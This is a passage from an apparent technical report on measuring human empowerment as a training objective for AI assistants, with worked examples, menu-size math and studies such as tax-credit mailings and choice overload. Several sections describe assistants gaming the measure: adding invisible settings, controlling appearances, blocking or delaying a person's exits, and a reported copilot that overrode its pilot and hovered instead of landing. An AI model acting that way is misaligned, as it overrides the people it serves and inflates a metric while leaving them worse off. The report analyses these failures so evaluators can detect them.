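Suppose a photo app has one setting, which makes pictures appear in color or in black and white. The person has 1 bit of empowerment by any count. The assistant then adds 19 on/off settings that change how the app stores and labels its files but not what appears on the screen. The person has time to change all twenty settings, so the assistant's state description now has 2^20 = 1,048,576 distinct outcomes, or 20 bits. The person's screen still shows only two different results, or 1 bit. If the hidden differences never matter to the person, the 19 added bits are inflation.

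Merging outcomes that the person cannot tell apart is a version of the merging described for the closets. Its advantage is that the designer does not have to decide which outcomes are similar. It would not have helped with the closets, because a person can tell them apart by the numbers on the doors.

Effective empowerment gave some protection against the closets because the person never opened them, but it gives less against imperceptible outcomes, which can be side effects of things the person does every day. Suppose four icons all open the same page, the person clicks each of them equally often, and the assistant starts recording which one was clicked. If the record is part of the state, effective empowerment rises from 0 bits to 2 (calculated by hand), even though the person still sees the same page every time.

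Conversely, if the assistant adds a display that lets the person see a difference they were already causing, the person gains usable control but the full-state figure stays the same. An assistant rewarded only for full-state empowerment therefore has no direct reason to explain anything. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) treats sensing as a many-to-one mapping from hidden states to observations and proves, for agents in general, that high empowerment alone is not enough for perfect prediction. Csaky recommends that objectives for AI agents distinguish between interface improvements, task-relevant control, and control over distractions.

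### Commands the person has never heard of

A person may be able to perceive an outcome but not know how to bring it about, or even that it is possible. Capacity does not account for this, because it is a maximum over actions that can include ones the person would never think of.

Suppose a text editor has 16 commands, each with a different visible result, and the person knows four of them. Capacity is log2 16 = 4 bits, or 2 bits if the maximum is taken over only the commands the person knows. If the assistant installs 48 more such commands without telling the person, capacity rises to log2 64 = 6 bits, but the person can do only what they could do before.

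Effective empowerment stays the same when the assistant installs the new commands, which is right as long as the person doesn't know about them. But it also gives no value to a command that the person could learn in a minute and would be glad to have. In principle, an assistant trained on the discounted sum of effective empowerment could be rewarded for teaching such a command, because the person's later use of it would count, but only if the assistant trained with people who can learn. In the Overcooked tests by Myers and colleagues, the simulated cook followed a policy trained to imitate recorded play, which would not learn a new technique unless someone retrained it.

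Ellis and colleagues did not compute effective empowerment directly for their coding assistant. They used an upper bound on it, the entropy of the programmer's next piece of text, which they estimated from a language model's predictions. The estimate can therefore count options the programmer does not know about. If the model predicts that one of three library functions will come next, each equally likely, the estimate is log2 3 = 1.58 bits, which favors stopping there and leaving the choice to the programmer. But a programmer who has heard of only one of the three has no choice to make, so their true figure is 0 bits (calculated by hand). This argument is based on how the estimate works, and the study did not observe this problem.

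### Unclaimed tax credits

The best evidence that people leave valuable options unused because they don't know about or understand them comes from public benefits, not from AI assistants. The earned income tax credit is a payment the United States makes to low-income workers through the tax system. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) cites an estimate that about a quarter of eligible people did not claim it in the 2005 tax year.

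Bhargava and Manoli worked with the IRS to send letters to 35,050 people in California who had filed a 2009 tax return and appeared eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, but had not claimed it or responded to a first reminder. To claim, they only had to sign a short worksheet and return it in a stamped envelope. Those who did received $511 on average. The researchers randomly varied the design of the letter, the worksheet and the envelope.

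The table gives the share of recipients who claimed for each of three of these mailings, along with two measures of empowerment calculated by hand for this reference. The calculation assumes that "paid" and "not paid" are the only outcomes, that every claim succeeds (about 1% were in fact denied), and that everyone who received the same mailing was equally likely to claim. The last row is hypothetical.

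| Mailing | Share who claimed | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense letter, longer worksheet | 14% | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Simple letter, short worksheet | 23% | 1 bit | 0.78 bits |
| Simple letter with the possible payment in its headline | 31% | 1 bit | 0.89 bits |
| Imaginary letter that persuades nearly everyone | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

Empowerment is the same in every row because everybody could have claimed, so it doesn't reflect any benefit from the better letters. Effective empowerment rises over the three real mailings, but it is highest when half of the recipients claim and falls after that. The imaginary letter would therefore get the lowest score even though it would do the most good. An evaluator can't use effective empowerment to measure how well people know their options.

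The experiment does not isolate unawareness. Every recipient had already received one notice about the credit, and there was no comparison group without a second one, so the 14% does not measure the effect of sending a letter. The differences between the mailings are firmer evidence because recipients were assigned at random, and they show that people respond to how simply and prominently an option is presented. In a separate survey of 1,139 clients at low-income tax clinics, 54% had heard of the credit. Even after reading about the program, a third of those who were eligible thought they were not. Bhargava and Manoli conclude that low awareness, confusion about the rules and complicated forms all contributed to eligible people not claiming the credit.

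A one-page flyer explaining the program lowered the response by about four percentage points, and people who saw it in an online survey found the material more complex. So an assistant that describes every new option at length may leave people knowing less about what they can do. When the mailings worked, some of the effect seems to have lasted. In the following tax year, 24.5% of the recipients claimed the credit, compared with 15.8% in the year before the experiment.

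In *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022) report six later preregistered experiments on the same credit, with a million observations. They varied the content, design, sender and medium of their messages and found no evidence that any variation made households more likely to file a return or claim the credit. They conclude that light-touch outreach cannot overcome the barriers facing low-income households that do not file returns. Bhargava and Manoli's recipients had already filed and needed only to provide a signature to get the money, which probably explains much of why outreach worked better for them. Telling people about an option helps when the remaining steps are easy, so an evaluator should not assume that a person has gained an option just because the assistant mentioned it.

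### Options that people consider

Economists have a formal model of choices in which people overlook some available options. The options a person pays attention to are called their consideration set, a term from marketing research. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) write S for all the available options and Γ(S) for those the person considers. The person picks the option in Γ(S) they like best. For example, someone using a search engine may choose the best result on the first page when a better one is on the second.

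The model makes one assumption about attention:

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S)$$

Removing an option that a person was not considering does not change which other options they consider. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a computer buyer who overlooks one model without knowing it. If the shop stops selling that model, the buyer will not notice.

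This modest assumption makes it possible to infer attention from choices. Suppose a buyer chooses laptop X when X, Y and Z are on sale, but chooses Z once Y is withdrawn. The withdrawal changed the buyer's choice, so it must have changed what they were considering, which means they had been considering Y. Since they chose X while considering Y, they prefer X to Y. If withdrawing Y makes no difference, we can't tell whether the buyer overlooked Y or considered it and preferred X.

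One could apply the model to empowerment by counting the options in Γ(S) instead of those in S. Suppose an assistant extends a list of search results from 10 to 100, and the person reads only the first page of ten. Empowerment rises from 3.32 bits to 6.64 if all results count, but stays at 3.32 if only the results the person considers count (calculated by hand). The person may be worse off, because new results at the top of the list can push the one they wanted off the first page.

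The model also separates two reasons why an option might go unused. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that a product may sell badly because consumers think little of it or because they have not noticed it, and that the firm should respond differently in each case. Similarly, an assistant should leave an unwanted option alone and tell the person about an unnoticed one, but effective empowerment is zero for both. The model's assumption about attention also holds for people who deliberately narrow their search to save effort. An option outside the consideration set is therefore not always unknown to the person, and an evaluator may have to ask.

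Goal-attainment power relies on a model of the human, and a designer can build people's knowledge and beliefs into that model. If the modelled person does not know about a command, they will not use it to reach a goal, so the command adds nothing to the measure. Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant maximising their measure would share useful information and teach people skills, though they call this an intuition and have not tested it. They also warn that training may produce a human model that is convenient but wrong, such as one in which people understand more than they do, and that an assistant that can raise the measure by changing beliefs may sometimes prefer false ones if these lead people to coordinate better. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts.

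### Recomputing the measure from the person's side

An evaluator can check a reported rise by recomputing empowerment using only the outcomes people can tell apart and the actions they know about. To find which outcomes people can tell apart, a tester sets the options at random, and a participant who doesn't know the settings reports what they notice. The tester has to choose the settings because participants who chose them could report what they remembered pressing. The evaluator then computes the capacity of the channel from settings to reports. If participants mix up two results in a tenth of the trials, the capacity for that pair is 0.53 bits instead of 1 (calculated by hand). No participant can sit through a million combinations, so for the photo app the tester would change one setting at a time and add a sample of combinations. This might miss effects that appear only when several settings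 change together.

For knowledge, the evaluator can ask people what they could do, or show them a result and ask them to produce it without help. The capacity calculation then includes only the actions they know. (A person may know a command and still choose the wrong one, which is a separate source of inflation.)

The next table gives these counts for the photo app, where the person starts with the color setting and uses both of its positions equally often. The last three columns count only outcomes the person can tell apart. All figures were calculated by hand.

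| What the assistant does | Full state | All settings | Settings the person knows | Settings as the person uses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Adds 19 settings with no visible effect | 20 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Adds a visible "sharp or soft" setting without mentioning it | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Adds that setting and explains it | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
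| Explains it, and the person uses all four combinations equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The column for known settings comes closest to what the person can do now. The difference between that column and the one for all settings shows how much the person might gain from an explanation.

The main drawback of counting only what people notice is that it excludes some of the most valuable things an assistant can do. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no color or smell. If an assistant repairs a ventilation switch, the person can now choose between safe and dangerous air, but they can't tell which they have until somebody falls ill. The repair adds 1 bit of empowerment when measured over the full state and none when measured over what the person perceives (calculated by hand). The count would also exclude a backup that nobody needs yet, or a cheaper tariff on a bill that nobody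 reads. An assistant trained on the corrected measure would have no reason to provide any of these.

A longer horizon captures some of these effects, since people eventually notice an illness or an empty bank account, but it also makes the measure harder to estimate. Another remedy is to make the effect noticeable, for example by installing a gas alarm, so that the repaired switch gives the person 1 bit by their own perception as well. However, the assistant could also make the 19 useless settings count by adding an indicator light for each.

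Training an assistant to increase empowerment as the person perceives it also rewards the assistant for controlling appearances. Suppose a thermostat dial can set its display to any of eight values but has no effect on the heating. The person's empowerment is log2 8 = 3 bits if measured by the display and zero if measured by the room's temperature. For effects such as gas, fire or lost savings, the designer can count the actual outcomes whether or not people notice them, but this requires a list of which outcomes matter.

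## Options the person cannot use: choice errors and large menus

People who can see every option and know what each one does still sometimes pick the wrong one. They click the neighbouring entry, mix up two commands, or get tired of comparing and take something that looks close enough. Measured empowerment does not account for these mistakes, so an assistant can raise it by adding options that the person will often fail to pick when they want them.

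Capacity is measured from the person's action to its outcome, so errors between those two lower it, but errors between what the person wants and what they do have no effect. In the corridor with four doors, a faulty guidance system that sent the person to a random room on half of their trips cut capacity from 2 bits to about 0.45. If the guidance system works but the person absent-mindedly walks to a random door on half of their trips, they still reach the room they want 62.5% of the time, the same as with the faulty system. Capacity stays at 2 bits, however, because each door leads reliably to its own room (calculated by hand).

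Effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves, but it doesn't reflect these mistakes either. If the absent-minded person wants each room equally often, they still use each door equally often, and the door determines the room. Their effective empowerment is therefore 2 bits (calculated by hand), the same as for someone who never makes a mistake.

Over many steps, capacity also counts every outcome that some sequence of actions would reach, even if the person couldn't find that sequence or carry it out. If a task has 100 steps and the person has a 1% chance of failing at each, they finish it about 37% of the time (0.99^100), but capacity still counts finishing it as a full option.

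*Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) explains that a larger set of options cannot reduce the best result available to someone who can evaluate every option without effort. But people with limited attention may take shortcuts when the set grows, which can leave them with a worse result. An assistant that maximizes capacity has no reason to account for this risk, and Heitzig and Potham point out that it would offer as many options as possible.

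### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power includes the person's mistakes, because its human model describes how the person would act under each possible goal. A goal is a set of states that would count as success. The capability $C_g(s)$, the person's discounted chance of attaining goal $g$ from state $s$, is 1 if $s$ already satisfies the goal and 0 if $s$ is a final state that does not. In every other state,

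$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The average takes in what the person would do if they held this goal, what the assistant does and what other people do. Heitzig and Potham discount because goals can lose their relevance over time. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.73. If they have only an even chance of reaching it then, and none later, the capability is 0.36 (by hand).

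The measure then combines the capabilities of all goals as $I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to reliable goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains this with coin tosses. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. If the person instead chooses which of two coins to toss, and each coin leads to one of two outcomes that the other cannot produce, four goals are possible, each with a capability of one half. With ζ = 1 the sum is still 2, but with ζ = 2 it is 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits. Capacity is 1 bit in both situations, because the outcome always shows which option the person chose.

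The 2026 paper derives this formula from axioms. One requires the measure to rise when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Another requires that delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher. These and several more conventional axioms leave only powers of $C$ with an exponent above 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. If each of $k$ goals comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log2 k. When ζ = 2, this is −log2 k, while a person who can bring about any of the $k$ goals for certain gets log2 k.

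In the corridor, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, the absent-minded person has log2(4 × 0.625²) = 0.64 bits of goal-attainment power. The figure for the faulty guidance system, calculated by hand, is the same, because goal-attainment power depends on how often the person succeeds and not on where the errors come from. Heitzig and Potham also prove that, for a single choice in which each outcome is a separate goal, goal-attainment power is at least as large as capacity if the person never errs and ζ = 1. This bound no longer holds once the model includes errors.

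The preference for reliability also allows an assistant to inflate goal-attainment power. Suppose a person would attain one goal 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the assistant changes these chances to 80% and 30%. With ζ = 2, goal-attainment power rises by 0.26 bits (calculated by hand). Yet someone equally likely to hold either goal still succeeds 55% of the time on average, and someone who holds the second goal is worse off.

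### The best size for a menu

Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 7 concerns an assistant that decides how many items to put on a menu. The person wants exactly one of the $k$ items and chooses once. They follow a Boltzmann model, a standard description of noisy choice in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to $e$ raised to β times the item's value. The wanted item has value 1 and the others 0, so the person picks the one they want with probability

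$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at β = 3 they are about 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item.

Each of the $k$ items is a possible goal, and each has the same capability $p$. (A discount would lower the figure for every menu by the same amount, so it can be left out.) The sum therefore has $k$ equal terms, and

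$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 p$$

Adding an item raises the first term, because there is one more goal to attain, and lowers the second, because every goal becomes harder to hit. To find the best size, treat $k$ as continuous and set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^{*} = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 items. The table shows results, calculated by hand, for smaller and larger menus.

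| Items on the menu | Capacity | Chance of picking the wanted item | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 69% | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 4.25 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 40 | 5.32 bits | 34% | 2.21 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 17% | 1.51 bits |
| 147 | 7.20 bits | 12% | 1.10 bits |

When the menu grows from 19 items to 100, capacity rises by 2.4 bits while goal-attainment power falls by 0.9.

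Whether that rise in capacity is inflation depends on what the person wants. If they only ever want one of the original 19 items, the rise is inflation, and they are worse off because their success rate falls from 53% to 17%. If they are equally likely to want any of the 100 items, the short menu includes the one they want only 19% of the time, so they succeed 10% of the time overall. With the long menu they succeed 17% of the time, which is a real gain even though goal-attainment power has fallen. By a hand calculation, the long menu gives the higher success rate whenever the chance that the person wants one of the 81 new items is above about 68%.

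The disagreement comes from ζ. At ζ = 1 the formula adds up the chances of success, and for this chooser the total rises with every new item, so the formula sets no limit on menu length. The highest-scoring menu has about 38 items at ζ = 1.5 and about 10 at ζ = 3. At the highest-scoring size, the chance of picking the wanted item is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, so an assistant that uses ζ = 2 will keep adding items until the person gets the wrong one nearly half the time. A designer who wants 90% reliability would need a ζ of about 10, which, by a hand calculation, limits this person to a menu of two items. The axioms don't determine how much reliability a person should give up for a wider choice.

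A designer who prefers to keep channel capacity as the measure could instead treat the person's intended choice as the channel's input, so that slips count as noise. For the chooser with β = 3, this capacity peaks at 1.45 bits with a menu of 9 items and falls to 0.48 bits with 100 (calculated by hand). Both corrections limit the menu's size, but the limits differ by a factor of two.

Proposition 7 also assumes that only one item suits the person and that the menu is a single flat list. Both assumptions make long menus look worse. If ten of the 100 items suit the person equally well, they pick a suitable one 69% of the time, as often as they find a single wanted item on a menu of ten. If the assistant sorts the 100 items into ten clear categories of ten, and the person is as reliable at each step as on any menu of ten, they find the one they want 48% of the time instead of 17%. Goal-attainment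 power rises from 1.51 bits to 4.51 (calculated by hand). An assistant with 100 useful things to offer may therefore do better to organize them than to hide 81 of them.

### An assistant that misjudges the person

Using goal-attainment power doesn't help if the assistant's model of the person is wrong. Suppose the person's true β is 3 but the assistant assumes 5. It then calculates that the person is 148 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item, and it prefers a menu of 147 items to one of 19. The following figures use ζ = 2 and were calculated by hand.

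| | 19 items | 147 items |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-attainment power, as the assistant calculates it | 3.92 bits | 5.22 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, with the person's true β | 2.40 bits | 1.10 bits |
| Chance of success, as the assistant calculates it | 89% | 50% |
| True chance of success | 53% | 12% |

The assistant would report a gain of 1.3 bits when the person had lost 1.3 bits. If the person wanted only the original 19 items, their success rate would have fallen by more than three quarters.

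Underestimating β makes the assistant too restrictive. If it assumes β = 2, it offers six items. The person picks the right one 80% of the time, but goal-attainment power is 1.94 bits instead of 2.40 (calculated by hand), and anyone who wants one of the 13 missing items cannot have it.

The difference between β = 3 and β = 5 can be very hard to detect on small menus. With two items, the person picks the right one 95% of the time at β = 3 and 99% of the time at β = 5. A tester who watched someone with β = 3 make 20 such choices would have a 38% chance of seeing no mistakes. With 19 items, the success rates are 53% and 89%, and a few dozen choices would usually be enough to tell them apart. The safest estimate of someone's reliability therefore comes from menus as large as the ones the assistant intends to offer.

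To count choice errors, a tester has to know what the person wanted. If somebody picks the seventh item on a list, the choice alone doesn't show whether it was a mistake. In an experiment, the tester can tell participants which item to find, but an assistant in ordinary use has to infer the person's goal, which empowerment methods are meant to avoid.

One fixed β may also be too simple. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe a person who sometimes acts from habit and sometimes makes a noisy but deliberate choice, with a β that can change with the situation. This gives the assistant a reason to put people in situations where they choose well. But the assistant could also inflate the figure by putting them in situations where the model overestimates how well they choose.

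The same reported rise can therefore be real or inflated. If the assistant adds a search box that makes the person as reliable as β = 5 describes, the 147-item menu gives them 5.22 bits. If β = 5 is only an assumption, the person has 1.10 bits. An evaluator has to find out whether the value of β came from observing people or from the designer's choice of model.

Heitzig and Potham guard against model errors by having the assistant maximize softly, usually taking the action with the highest score but sometimes taking others. This limits the harm when the model overrates one unusual action. It helps less when β is misjudged, because that error distorts the scores of all the menus in the same direction, so the assistant would still tend to choose long ones.

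These results so far come from models. Heitzig and Potham prove Proposition 7 but leave the empirical validation of their approach to a companion paper. The experiments with assistants trained on effective empowerment can't show whether the results hold for real people, because they used simulated ones, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that real people may behave differently.

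### Do long menus hurt real people?

Psychologists have studied long menus for decades under the name "choice overload", with mixed results. In the best-known experiments, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered either 6 or 24 exotic jams at a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 40% of passers-by stopped at the small display and 60% at the large one. Of those who stopped, 30% bought jam after seeing the small display and 3% after seeing the large one. That works out to about 12 buyers per hundred passers-by for the small display and 2 for the large one.

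In another of their experiments, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those offered 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. At the end, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those offered six.

Later studies often failed to find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. Across 63 comparisons, the mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The meta-analysis included a repeat of the jam study with 504 participants in a German supermarket, which found no overload.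 Repeats of the chocolate study with chocolates and with jelly beans also found none. Published studies were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, and earlier studies more likely than later ones, which suggests that the first striking results exaggerated the effect.

The number of options can matter even though the average effect is near zero. The results varied more than chance would explain, and some of the variation followed a pattern. In three experiments by Alexander Chernev that the meta-analysis included, a larger set strengthened people's preference for what they had picked by about 0.3 standard deviations if they had a clear ideal in mind, and weakened it by 0.5 to 0.7 if they didn't. In a study of pencils, having 30 instead of 6 made little difference to satisfaction when the pencils differed in only one attribute, but lowered it by 0.8 standard deviations when they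 differed in six. Scheibehenne and colleagues still could not identify any condition sufficient to produce overload.

In a later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they prefer, or they want to spend little effort on choosing. After accounting for these factors, they found that the number of options had a significant overall effect. The two meta-analyses disagree about the overall effect, but both found that people with clear preferences cope better with long menus. This is a good reason not to treat β as a fixed trait, since the same person may choose very reliably from a long list of familiar songs but unreliably from a short list of insurance policies.

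Most of this research measured whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were. Those measures don't quite suit an evaluation of empowerment, since someone who walks away from 24 jams may not have wanted jam. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant experiment. Participants rated posters and later chose from sets of 6, 12, 16 or 24 of them. The researchers scored each choice by how far the chosen poster's earlier rating fell below the highest rating in the set. In the first experiment, with 17 participants, this gap widened as the sets grew, mainly when the sets contained only posters the participant had rated highly.

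These results should be read cautiously because the best poster in a larger set tends to be better, so the shortfall can grow even if the chosen poster is as good as before. The ratings also varied more within the attractive sets than within the unattractive ones, which left more room to fall short. The experiment gives stronger evidence about filtering the menu, a popular remedy. People decided faster when choosing among attractive posters (5.9 seconds against 7.4) and looked at a smaller share of them. In a second experiment, with 28 participants, people's own shortlists also sped up their decisions without improving them. Seo and colleagues conclude that people used the easier task to save effort. An assistant that filters a menu should therefore not assume that the person will choose more carefully from what remains.

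Some recent evidence also supports offering more options. Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, randomly offered 652 people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. Participants offered 4 or 16 had more than three times the odds of trying an exercise as those offered only one, and they were more satisfied with their decision. The researchers had expected anxious participants to do worse with 16 exercises, but found tentative evidence that these participants got more out of their chosen exercise when they had 16 options. Sixteen is still far fewer than a software assistant could generate, so the study doesn't show that hundreds would be harmless.

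The practical approach is to test several menu sizes with the people who will use them, because these experiments support neither continually adding options nor cutting every menu to 19 options. UCLA Anderson Review reports that researchers who studied online recommendations advise retailers to run similar tests to find the most profitable size. An evaluator of empowerment would instead look for the size at which people most often get what they came for. Such tests take participants' time and require realistic tasks, and the results may not apply to other kinds of menus.

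### Help with carrying out a choice

Sometimes people can easily choose an option but struggle to carry it out. American students who want government money for college have to complete a federal form, which had more than a hundred questions when Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) studied it in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*. They ran a randomized experiment with low-income families who were having their taxes prepared at H&R Block offices. Some families received help completing the form on the spot, along with an estimate of the aid they could get and the tuition costs of nearby colleges. Others received the same information but no help with the form.

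Families who received both help and information submitted more applications, and their children were more likely to attend college. Among high school seniors whose parents received the help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of those whose parents did not. Families who received only the information did no better than families who received neither. As with the tax credit, the help would not increase measured capacity, because every family could have applied without it. It would increase measured goal-attainment power, provided that the human model allowed for people giving up halfway through a long form.

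This experiment is better evidence for the problem than the research on jam, because it compared knowing about an option with being able to use it and tracked the consequences for years. But it involved only one form, and a person sat beside the family, so it doesn't show that a software assistant would help as much.

Hands-on help may also leave the person dependent on the assistant. Suppose someone completes such a form 90% of the time with an assistant and 35% of the time alone. A measure taken with the assistant present would record 90%. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence by having the assistant assume that it might stop working. If it expects to be unavailable one time in ten, it would calculate the person's chance of success as 84.5%. Teaching them until they could succeed 80% of the time alone would raise this to 89%, a gain of only 4.5 percentage points for what might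 be hours of teaching. An assistant that also counts the delay may decide that the lessons aren't worth the time. A designer who wants people to become independent would therefore have to assume a much higher rate of failure or measure people's success without the assistant.

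## Keeping the person in states with many open options

Using one option often means giving up others. Someone who boards the noon train to Rome can no longer take the noon train to Vienna. Measured empowerment therefore tends to fall when a person does what they set out to do, and an assistant can keep the figure high by preventing them from doing it. This can happen even when the options are all wanted, visible and easy to use, because the measure counts them again at every step while the person waits.

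### A junction with four exits

Suppose a person stands at a junction with four exits, each leading to a different place they cannot leave. They have log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment at the junction and log2 1 = 0 bits after taking any exit.

An assistant trained over many steps usually maximises a discounted sum. If each step counts for γ = 0.9 times as much as the last, a person who leaves after T steps at the junction contributes

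$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 2\gamma^t \;=\; 20\,(1 - 0.9^{T})$$

Leaving after one step scores 2 bits, leaving after ten steps scores 13.0, and never leaving scores 20 (calculated by hand, like the other figures for the junction). The person has the same four exits throughout. Someone undecided may welcome the extra time, but the score rises just as much for someone who chose an exit at the start.

Most designers would also reward the assistant for something other than empowerment. Suppose the assistant earns a reward R when the person leaves, and each bit of empowerment is worth c. If the person leaves after T steps, the total is

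$$20c\,(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T R \;=\; 20c + \gamma^T (R - 20c)$$

When R is larger than 20c, the last term is positive and shrinks with waiting, so the assistant's best choice is to let the person go at once. When R is smaller than 20c, the last term is negative and waiting moves it toward zero, so the best choice is never to let them go. In this model, a small change in the weight can switch the assistant between these extremes. If R is 10, an assistant with c = 0.45 lets the person go at once, and one with c = 0.55 never does.

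The threshold also depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 200 bits instead of 20, so a tenth of the weight is enough to make the assistant hold the person back.

An assistant can influence which exit a person takes as well as when they take it. If exit A leads to a second junction with four exits and the others lead to dead ends, going through A keeps the person's empowerment at 2 bits, while going through B, C or D reduces it to zero. The assistant then has a reason to steer everyone toward A, including people who want B.

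### The copilot that would not land

The spacecraft study by Du and colleagues is an experiment in which this failure occurred. Their copilot learned from the sum of two terms:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

The first term rewards a successful landing. The second is the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ times an estimate of the person's empowerment in their current state.

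The game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The landing site changes from game to game, and the player fails if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time. The copilot could observe the craft's position, speed and tilt but not the landing site. It kept a record of the player's last 20 actions and replaced an action when it rated that action more than a set margin below the best one. Du and colleagues computed the bonus by simulating ten random trajectories from each state and using the variance of the craft's final positions as a stand-in for empowerment.

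The copilots were first trained with simulated pilots, using bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 gave the best results. At that weight, a pilot who took a wrong action 30% of the time landed on 30.7% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with a copilot that had no bonus. A pilot who tended to repeat the previous action landed about equally often with either copilot, at 37.3% and 38.4%.

The 20 human participants each practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first, in case players improved as they went on. The bonus raised the landing rate from 17% to 33%, a statistically significant difference. Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with it too (4.7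 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

With larger weights, the copilot focused more on keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too large, it tended to override the pilot and just hover. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant optimising mainly for empowerment can prevent landing altogether. They describe the hovering only qualitatively, so their study shows that the failure happens but not how often or at what weight it begins.

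The junction example suggests why the size of the bonus mattered. A stable craft in the air can move in many directions, while a landed craft stays where it is and the game is over. A small bonus raised the success rate because stability helps a pilot who wants to land, but a large bonus made staying stable in the air worth more than landing.

### Whether the calculation assumes the person is free

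A measure of a pilot's control could reward a copilot for hovering even if the copilot overrides every command the pilot gives. This could happen if the measure is calculated from simulated trajectories that send random commands straight to the thrusters. Those trajectories show where the craft could go if nobody interfered, so the copilot could receive the bonus without ever letting the pilot steer.

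At the junction, suppose the person tries to leave at every step and the assistant blocks a share q of the attempts, whichever exit they choose. An attempt then succeeds with probability 1 − q, and a blocked attempt tells an observer nothing about which exit the person wanted. The capacity under the assistant's actual behaviour is therefore 2(1 − q) bits. The person is still at the junction after t steps with probability q^t, so the discounted score is

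$$\frac{2(1-q)}{1-0.9q}$$

A calculation that assumes free exits counts the full 2 bits for every step the person is still there, which gives 2/(1 − 0.9q).

| Share of attempts the assistant blocks | Score if the calculation assumes free exits | Score under the assistant's actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 50% | 3.6 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 90% | 10.5 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 100% | 20 bits | 0 bits |

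Blocking exits raises the score tenfold if the score is computed without the assistant's interventions, and cuts it to zero if they are included. An evaluator who sees a high score should therefore check whether the designer's calculation included all of them. If it didn't, the evaluator can recompute the score by having a simulated person attempt each exit while the assistant does what it normally does.

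Effective empowerment is defined to account for the assistant's actual behaviour, so an assistant trained on an accurate estimate of it gains nothing by blocking every exit. This protection makes training harder, because a state's empowerment depends on what the assistant does there and the designer must re-estimate it whenever the assistant's behaviour changes.

### Delay, persuasion and reversible choices

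Calculating empowerment with the assistant in place reveals whether the assistant blocks the exits. But an assistant can keep the score high without blocking anything in at least three ways. All of them were derived by hand for this report, and none has been observed in an experiment here.

**Delay.** Suppose the measure has a ten-step horizon. The assistant answers a request to leave with nine steps of questions, lets the person change the request at any point, and on the tenth step opens the exit they last asked for. The person does determine where they end up, so each of the ten steps counts for 2 bits and the total is 13.0. A one-step horizon would expose the delay, because the person would have no control until the tenth step and the total would be 0.77 bits, less than the 2 bits for leaving at once. But a short horizon would also give no credit for help that takes time to work.

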